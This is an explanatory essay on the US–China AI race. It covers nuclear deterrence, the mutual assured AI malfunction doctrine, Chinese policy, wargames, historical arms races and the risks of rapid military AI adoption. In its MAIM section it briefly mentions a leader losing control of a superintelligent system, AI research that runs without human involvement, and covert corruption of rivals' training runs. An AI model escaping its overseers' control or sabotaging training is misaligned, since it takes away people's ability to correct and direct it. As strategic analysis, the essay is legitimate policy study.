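A small gap can still be decisive for a particular task. In the British test, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while its successors always did. Pruet and colleagues describe a similar effect in military planning. A commander whose AI looks nine moves ahead will fall into a trap that does its damage on the tenth, but one whose AI looks eleven ahead will not. They call AI "spiky" if it has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity.

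But the network in the test stayed the same from one model to the next. A real rival would use its own, slightly weaker models to find and repair flaws, and within months it might have a model as good as the one that attacked it. A short lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the rival cannot undo later. The most important example would be destroying the rival's nuclear weapons.

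### Could AI remove a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons limit what other kinds of superiority can achieve. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, and before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun it. Now an invader would risk losing cities. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win the auction even with a weaker army.

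To escape this limit, the leader would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability. Lalwani listed three ways to do so: destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that leaders use to order a launch, or build defenses that stop the surviving missiles.

**Submarines** are the hardest targets. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) expects an AI leader to be able to afford large fleets of satellites that can spot submarines for a while, and underwater drones that can then follow them. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine underwater. It could also use AI to steer drones that imitate submarines,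 according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior if the oceans became transparent.

The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same moment. If ten are at sea and it has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is only 60 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance for each, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

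**Mobile launchers**, which China and Russia have, seem more vulnerable. Crews hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and often move them at night or under cloud. Finding them means searching a vast number of satellite images for a vehicle whose appearance is well known (China puts its launchers on parade). AI does this kind of task well. Most of the countermeasures are cheap, such as more netting, more decoys and faster trucks. In a crisis, the defender might also attack the satellites, though this would be very provocative.

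Command systems may be the most plausible target for AI, given how quickly models are improving at cyber operations. In 2025, Fearon proposed disconnecting these systems from outside networks much more rigorously. For links that have to use radio, he suggested strong encryption and random codes that sender and receiver keep on paper. Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some algorithms but have not named them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any military system uses them. The paper codes, however, don't depend on the mathematics behind those algorithms. The damage from a successful cyberattack on communications would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the enemy repaired it.

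Missile defense has always been uneconomical. Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI lowered the interceptor's price to $100,000, and the rival had no such help, the defender could buy more interceptors than the rival could buy missiles. Fearon replies that a state facing near-perfect missile defense would find other means of delivery, such as underwater drones or small bombs that agents smuggle in and hide in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defense.

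Pimpale's broader argument is the best reply to the skeptics. He thinks cost rather than physics has made a disarming strike impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. His evidence is that much of the cost of aerospace products comes from office work. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration make up about half to 70 percent of spending.

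These figures only partly support Pimpale's argument. If AI made all of that work free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold saving would also require production to become about 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this, because engineering and testing also account for much of the price of components. But his example assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. If it became only ten times cheaper, it would cost as much as the missile it was meant to stop. That could still be enough for a much richer country, but only if its rival's costs stayed the same, which is unlikely if the rival's AI is just months behind.

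Even an attacker with excellent AI could not rehearse the attack on the real target. Lalwani asked whether a president would trust an AI system's list of the locations of every Chinese nuclear weapon enough to risk the country on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to be the aggressor. Pimpale thinks leaders might have fewer scruples in the future, because more accurate missiles could use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

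Speed matters most for military superiority if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that this could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability", especially if the breakthrough is in processing intelligence, because rivals might not notice it. By contrast, rivals would easily notice tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and would have years to respond. He also expects armed forces to need time to test and rehearse anything new, however quickly the technology arrives.

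Other critics doubt that anyone can put limits on superintelligence. Fearon asked how one can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that a threat isn't necessarily improbable because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it does little to support racing. As Fearon says, if AI could have almost any power, no government could be trusted with it, including one's own.

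The skeptics have the better case for the next several years, at least against a rival that keeps improving its forces. If an American lead in AI could not remove China's deterrent, then a Chinese lead could not remove America's either. The United States could therefore survive a period of being second, and it would need less trust in China to slow its own AI development.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

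In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. He tests this idea against the more common view that a country becomes powerful by dominating the newest industries.

Ding looks at three industrial revolutions. Eighteenth-century France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and became the leading economy. Japan took much of the world market for semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to the United States using computers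 in more of its economy and training more people to work with them.

Technologies usually take decades to spread on this scale. Factories first used electricity as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power, and took a long time to find better ways to use it. If AI follows this pattern, a country gains more from training engineers and reorganizing its agencies than from having the best model six months early. This supports adopting AI quickly but gives little reason to rush to develop the next model.

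AI may not follow the pattern, though. It needs no new wiring, and by early 2026, little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, according to Pruet and colleagues. Unlike electric motors, AI can also aid its own adoption, for instance by training people to use it or writing the software that connects it to an old database. The pattern is also drawn from only three industrial revolutions, and the countries differed in many other ways.

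A more specific objection is that Ding's theory is about economic leadership over decades. A spy agency does not need the rest of the economy to modernize before it breaks into a foreign network or reads a rival's messages. A few hundred people with one very good model might be enough, so being first could matter more in espionage than in manufacturing.

Defending against such an agency takes far more people. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic research and moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Both companies are young and have plenty of engineers. Banks, hospitals and ministries with decades of old equipment will probably take longer.

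## Does racing deter a rival or provoke it?

An American lead in AI probably could not remove China's nuclear deterrent in the next several years, but Chinese leaders might still fear that it could, and they would act on that fear. A rival that sees America pulling ahead could become more cautious, as defenders of the move-fast doctrine expect, but it could also speed up its own program or try to sabotage the American one.

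### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would attack a rival's AI projects before they let that rival dominate them. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War balance in which either superpower would have brought about its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack.

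*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state trailing in AI has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's project while it still can. If the leader builds superintelligence, the trailing state may lose its independence or, if the leader loses control of the system, perish along with everyone else. Promises would not help much, and the paper says that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would be used only for peaceful purposes.

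"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges forms of sabotage as an escalation ladder. A rival state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then launch open cyberattacks. It would bomb data centers or power plants only as a last resort. At each step, the leading state would have reason to fear that worse may follow. Frontier AI is an easy target at present because data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most laboratories have weak security.

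The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, rather than just assisting people, and design their successors. Racing to start a recursion invites attack because it may be the fastest route to superintelligence, and a rival that waits too long may be unable to stop the leader. A leader that advances more slowly and lets its rivals see what it is doing gives them less reason to attack.

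MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and a recommendation about what they should do. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough probabilities on the prediction, with the United States as the leader:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- if so, a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months
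- if so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but even a much lower chance of that outcome would be a serious drawback of sprinting.

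### Would the threat of sabotage stop a sprint?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, since everyone can tell when one has happened. An AI company, by contrast, can automate a little more of its research each month, and there may never be a month when bombing it seems justified.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But there may be other reasons for that. Delaney gives a better example. Russia does not know exactly which of its aircraft NATO would shoot down, and it would probably send more if it knew that NATO would let them all pass.

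A state also has to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Satellite photographs do not show whether a data center's chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are probably right, but poor visibility also makes racing riskier for the leader, because a rival that cannot see well may attack when the leader is nowhere near superintelligence.

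A rival may also attack too late. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that MAIM requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. If a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would have to act before it started. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, but nobody has seen a recursion, so a nervous government might still plan for days or weeks.

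Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that sabotage would do enough harm to deter any state. A state loses its program whether it halts the program itself or a rival destroys it. Suppose dominance is worth 10, having no program is worth 0, and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping a sprint. Sprinting is then worth 2 on average and halting is worth 0, so the state has reason to sprint.

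But MAIM does not require a state to give up AI. If a state can stay below the red line and keep an ordinary AI industry worth 4, it no longer gains by sprinting. The threat can therefore work even against a state that strongly wants to dominate, if that state knows roughly where the line is and trusts its rivals not to attack below it. Schelling thought every threat must come with this kind of assurance.

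A leader might also try to make its projects impossible to sabotage, by putting data centers underground or spreading a training run across many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such protection takes a lot of time and money, and that a state that builds it while refusing inspections shows its rivals that it has hostile intentions.

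Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. But a company that wants to stop spies from stealing its best model needs many of the same defenses that stop sabotage, and it can't easily keep out thieves while letting in saboteurs. Delaney accepts the implication that people who prefer MAIM to an American sprint should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security. This is awkward advice for the United States, because a spy who stole a model's weights could wipe out much of the country's lead overnight.

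It is unclear whether a state would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But none of the three targeted countries had nuclear weapons. When China was about to get them in the early 1960s, American officials considered an attack but decided against it. The Iraqi case also suggests that bombing can backfire, because Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more people and money into a secret weapons program.

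Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while most politicians think of superintelligence as science fiction. But they think leaders might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

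Covert sabotage is much more likely than bombing. Intelligence agencies already break into one another's networks. A government can deny responsibility for a cyberattack, and it can order one without being certain that superintelligence is near. An American sprint toward superintelligence would therefore probably provoke some sabotage, even if it didn't lead to war.

### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr says Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM would replace this with a permanent threat to attack first. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of sites that the other's AI industry depends on. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so the threat might even encourage that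 state to hurry.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also hide, disperse and defend its data centers, prepare its infrastructure for AI-enabled attacks, gather better intelligence, and invest enough not to fall decisively behind. Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no state ever has to choose between attacking and submitting.

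Others at RAND have taken up the same problem:

- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience. Their strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. It aims to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whoever builds it first.
- Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. They consider two temptations: to deny AGI to a rival, and to secure its advantages for oneself. The leader might therefore start the war.
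- Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China, much as earlier game theorists did with the nuclear rivalry.

MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to protect them. In the Cold War, protecting missiles that could retaliate was stabilizing, but protecting cities was destabilizing because a state that could shield its cities might feel free to attack. A data center could be like either. The same one may run a country's cyber defenses and design a weapon to disarm a rival in a single week. Protecting it makes everyone calmer when it is running the defenses, but makes the rival more afraid when it is designing the weapon.

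Mazarr's plan is better if progress is gradual, and MAIM makes more sense if a sudden leap is possible. But under both plans, a state is safer if its rivals do not believe it is trying to dominate them.

In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the rivalry more stable by bringing clarity. States may fear AGI partly because nobody knows what it will do, so finding out sooner could be useful. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks that unrestrained competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument would be stronger if states could learn about AGI only by building it, or if both sides learned the same thing at the same time.

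### Is China racing to superintelligence?

How China would react to an American sprint depends partly on what it wants from AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examined this in four ways and found "a messy and still-developing mix". AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

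Official Chinese policy puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly than on building superintelligence. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan set targets for the uptake of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but it set no comparable target for superintelligence.

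Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. Such talk attracts investors and engineers in China, as in California, so it does not prove that the government shares the goal. But a government can change its mind quickly, and if China's did, it could build on these companies' work.

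Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls they would expect in a race like the nuclear one. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim seems too strong now that Alibaba's chief executive talks about superintelligence in public, but it is closer to the truth about Chinese government policy, as far as outsiders can see.

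American policy is not consistent either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, yet in 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take the chip decision as a sign that Washington has not always behaved as if it were racing. Chinese analysts could reasonably disagree about whether American rhetoric or chip sales are the better guide to Washington's intentions.

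Chinese leaders often describe American technology policy as an attempt to hold their country back. Xi Jinping complained in 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment" of China. In February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in Paris that bad relations between China and the United States were making AI's risks harder to manage. That July, three days after the White House published its plan for "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for cooperation.

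These statements are partly propaganda, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to ask the leader to share. But they fit Jervis's spiral model at least as well as they fit a greedy rival. They also suggest that Chinese officials do not see American speed as a reassuring sign of strength.

Despite Chinese complaints about containment, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not yet expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage, Mazarr says. These experts see the competition as gradual and expect widespread use and open-source models to matter as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that more of China's influential people doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

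If China mainly wants to spread useful AI, it has no sprint to superintelligence for an American one to deter, but an American sprint might persuade Beijing to start one. For now, China would also have little reason to try to stop the American sprint by bombing, because its leaders would not think that anything decisive was about to happen.

If China is secretly pursuing superintelligence, the United States has a stronger reason to stay ahead. But Chinese leaders would then understand well what an American superintelligence could do to them, so they would be more likely to attack or sabotage the U.S. project.

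China's record suggests that it tries to match American advances. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's "Sputnik moment", and in 2017 the State Council announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. When the United States restricted chip exports, China put more money into making its own. The plan had other causes, and China would surely have wanted good AI and chips anyway. Still, it is hard to find a case in which an American advance in AI made China give up.

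CNAS notes that prospects for talks improved after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel. It also recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. These are only a think tank's suggestions, but if Americans would consider stopping a Chinese AGI project, they should expect Chinese planners to consider stopping an American one.

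### What happens in wargames

No two countries have ever raced to superintelligence, so researchers sometimes ask people to simulate such a race. In Intelligence Rising, a game that began at the University of Cambridge, usually four teams represent large technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. The teams invest in research, compete for chips and talent, make deals and respond to crises. The organizers have published lessons from 43 games run over four years.

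*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) reports that companies in the game usually raced each other, and that they talked about safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The organizers said this had become more of a concern over time. Attacks on the chip supply slowed AI down but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold.

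*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises with a different design, in which participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

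Games like these are poor evidence of how likely a war is. Players risk nothing by ordering an air strike, and Intelligence Rising includes, by design, AI powerful enough to be worth fighting over. The RAND result is more useful because it shows how beliefs affect choices. People who saw the same scenario became more aggressive if they believed in a first-mover advantage. The more advocates of speed spread that belief, the more aggression they should expect from the other side.

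### Four earlier races

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that was faster than any other and had ten 12-inch guns, when most had four. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, believed that another country would soon build such a ship if Britain did not. He was right, because Japan and the United States were already working on similar designs. Germany had begun to expand its fleet in 1898, so the *Dreadnought* did not start the naval race.

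HMS Dreadnought made Britain's many older battleships much less valuable, which gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. Germany began its own dreadnoughts in 1907 and widened the Kiel Canal so that they could pass through it. By 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it admitted and might have 17 of the new ships, or even 21, by the spring of 1912. Germany turned out to have nine by that date, but the panic led Britain to order eight ships in a single year instead of the planned four.

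Building quickly served Britain well. When war came in 1914, it had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, and it kept control of the sea. By then Germany had shifted money from its navy to its army. But Britain won the naval race because it had more shipyards and was willing to spend more on ships. Its head start in design lasted only three years, until the first German dreadnought entered service in 1909. The head start in design resembles a lead in AI models, while the advantage in shipyards resembles a lead in chips.

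Germany's naval buildup shows how racing can provoke a rival. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz thought that a fleet strong enough to damage the Royal Navy would make Britain treat Germany with more respect. Instead, Britain outbuilt Germany and moved closer to France and Russia, Germany's likely enemies on land.

**The Manhattan Project.** German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to America feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, but American investigators didn't find this out until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else kept working, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

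The Manhattan Project is the best historical case for racing when a state cannot tell what its rival is doing. Coming second to Hitler would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a great effort. The bomb also gave the United States a four-year nuclear monopoly and may have shortened the war with Japan, though historians still disagree about that. But the original reason for hurrying, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first, disappeared before the work was done, and the project did not slow down.

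The project also spurred a different rival, the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies obtained the design, and Stalin made the program a top priority after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested a near copy of the American bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date was 1953.

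After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. But in the autumn of 1961 the Soviets had only about four intercontinental missiles ready to launch, far fewer than the Americans had.

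Haste helped the United States by giving it the well-protected Minuteman and Polaris missiles sooner, but the country also bought more of them than it needed, in response to a missile gap that did not exist. An American official announced in October 1961 that the United States was well ahead, and the next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly as a cheap way to catch up. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

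Khrushchev's boasts had led the United States to build a larger arsenal. An AI company or government that exaggerates its progress could provoke its rivals in the same way. The episode also complicates Kreps's point about clarity, because the Americans learned the truth mainly from satellite photographs, which they could have taken without building any extra missiles.

In the 1960s American planners feared that Soviet defenses would soon be able to stop single warheads, so they developed missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets, known as MIRVs. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. The Soviet defenses turned out to be limited, and a 1972 treaty restricted them to very few interceptors. The United States kept deploying MIRVs even though the original reason for them had largely gone.

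The United States was ahead at first in deploying missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviets deployed their own from the mid-1970s, and because their missiles were larger, each could carry more warheads. To see why this was dangerous, suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying it. The attack would destroy about 75 percent of the silos.

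| | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos it aims at | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 625 |
| Ten warheads per missile | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 250 |

If each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker uses up its own missiles and leaves its victim with most of theirs. With ten warheads per missile, whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, so both sides have more reason to be nervous in a crisis. Multiple warheads were less of a problem on submarines, which are hard to find, and there they made retaliation more certain. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States began deploying multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with them would be like. The United States removed the last extra warheads from its land-based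 missiles in 2014, more than 40 years after it started the competition.

In all four cases the leader overestimated a rival, and its rivals eventually responded by building more. Speed brought lasting security when it produced submarines and protected silos, or when the leader had far more industrial capacity. However, these races may be famous because they were dramatic, and a race in which the rival quietly gave up would be less well known.

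### Do arms races cause wars?

Statistical studies avoid this problem by counting every case that fits a definition. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics quickly found that Wallace had counted the world wars many times over, once for each pair of countries that fought, and that his measure of an arms race could give a high score when only one side was building up. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different rules and found a much weaker relationship. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them. Later studies, which followed rivals over many years, again found that arms races and war tend to go together, though less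 strongly than Wallace had thought.

Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would not prove that races cause wars, because countries that expect to fight are more likely to arm. Imagine 100 pairs of rival states, 40 of them hostile and 60 fairly friendly. Half of the hostile pairs and a tenth of the friendly ones go to war, whether or not they race. But 30 of the hostile pairs race, compared with 10 of the friendly ones. Then 16 of the 40 racing pairs go to war, as do 10 of the other 60. The racing pairs fight more than twice as often (40 percent against 17), although racing has no effect on whether they fight.

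Choosing only serious disputes can also bias the result in the other direction. If an arms race deterred a state from starting a dispute, Wallace's data would not include that success. Glaser avoids both problems by asking whether a state had a safer option at the time, but researchers have to judge this case by case, and they often disagree.

Susan Sample found in the 1990s that the link between arms build-ups and war was clear before 1945 but mostly disappeared afterward. The most likely explanation is nuclear weapons, which make leaders much more reluctant to let a dispute become a war. If so, the record since 1945 is reassuring about races that leave both sides able to retaliate, but much less so about a race to build AI that could take that ability away.

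## Does releasing early and fixing later work for armed forces?

Moving faster in AI makes a state safer only if its forces can rely on the AI they field, however a rival responds. In his January memo, Hegseth called for new models to be in use within 30 days of release, on the assumption that armed forces should adopt AI early and fix problems as they turn up. Software companies have long worked this way, with good results.

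### What software companies learned about breaking things

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, gave the method its best-known slogan, "move fast and break things". In a 2012 letter to investors, reprinted in Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, 'Move Fast And Break Things'?*, he wrote that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Andrew Bosworth, a longtime Facebook executive, later explained in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* that the slogan meant risking a good product to get a better one. Facebook did this when it opened its successful site for college students to everyone.

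Facebook dropped "break things" from its motto for the sake of speed. In 2014 Zuckerberg told a conference that the new motto was "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure), the Associated Press reported. He explained that breaking things had not made the company faster because "we had to slow down to fix these bugs" (quoted in Hoffmann 2014, *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*).

Frequent releases still suit software well. A company can send a new version to one percent of its users, see within minutes that payments are failing, and restore the old version before most customers notice. The mistake costs the company little and is easy to see, contain and reverse. Small releases also make faults easier to trace. If an engineer changes one thing and the site breaks, the cause is obvious, but finding a fault among the thousands of changes in a yearly release can take weeks.

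DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, has studied software teams for more than a decade. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes and how long each change takes to reach users, and instability by how many releases need urgent repair. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers, calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth". About 40 percent of respondents belonged to groups that did well on both speed and stability.

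A software team can evidently be both fast and reliable. But a slow team might not stay reliable if its manager ordered it to hurry. The fast teams may owe their speed to good automated tests and well-designed systems. Another 15 percent of respondents worked more slowly and still produced stable, high-quality software.

AI tools have brought back some of the trade-off between speed and stability. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. A year later, people who used AI more were delivering software faster, but it was still less stable. DORA also tested whether AI lets teams fix failures so quickly that the failures matter less, and found no evidence that it does. These findings come from comparing survey answers, so something other than AI could explain part of the difference.

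Newer data from companies' own systems are more encouraging about quality, though less so about speed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. Success rates had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were not shipping any faster, because AI made it easier to start work than to review and finish it. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes a similar pattern. Developers merged 98 percent more batches of code, but their organizations delivered no more than before. In war, armed forces may have much less time to check code.

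### Which of these advantages survive in war?

Armed forces use AI for very different jobs, and some of them resemble commercial software much more than others.

| Use of AI | What a mistake may cost | When people find out | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting office documents | Wasted time | When someone reads the document | Usually |
| Guiding a small drone to a military vehicle | A cheap drone, sometimes a life | Usually within minutes | They can restore the old software before the next flight |
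| Choosing targets from intelligence | Civilian lives, wasted weapons | Often months later, or never | No |
| Warning of a nuclear attack | Possibly a nuclear war | Within minutes, which may be too late | Only before anyone launches |

Armed forces also face enemies who look for faults in their systems and have good reason to keep quiet about them, whereas users complain when a website breaks. An enemy who learns that a certain paint pattern confuses American targeting software may wait to use it until the battle that matters most. Months of smooth use in peacetime are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than they would be for a shopping site.

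A fault can also affect many units at once, since all those using the same model may share its weakness. Companies limit this risk by releasing a new version to a few users first. An armed force could do the same, but only if the deadline for adoption leaves enough time.

### The case for hurrying

The present system is slow, and some of the delay adds little safety. Before a program can run on a military network, an official must grant it an "authority to operate". Lieutenant Sean Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) reports that all three services it examined routinely take three to six months or longer to grant one. At that pace, troops may receive a model just as its maker replaces it, which was Hegseth's complaint.

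Much of the testing is repetition. Suppose the Air Force certifies an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines will need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers don't have to look at the Air Force's evidence, and the services have no joint standard for sample sizes or acceptable risk. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules case by case, but Courtney would prefer a permanent approval process with different tiers of certification, which would save time without skipping useful tests.

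In Ukraine, a force that adapts slowly can lose the use of its weapons. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite navigation, at first hit its target there about 70 percent of the time, according to the defense researcher Daniel Patt. Russian jamming cut this to about 6 percent within weeks. Drone units also faced jamming and responded by changing radio frequencies and software, often within days. When Russia began to use large numbers of drones controlled through optical fiber, which jammers cannot affect, Ukraine built its own. A drone that passes every test in spring may be useless by autumn, so long testing can itself make a force less safe.

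The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* supports the January strategy but recommends pairing every waiver with continuous evaluation and tracking "rollback time", the time a unit takes to return to the previous version. This is a sensible rule to borrow from software, because an early release is much safer if someone has already practiced undoing it.

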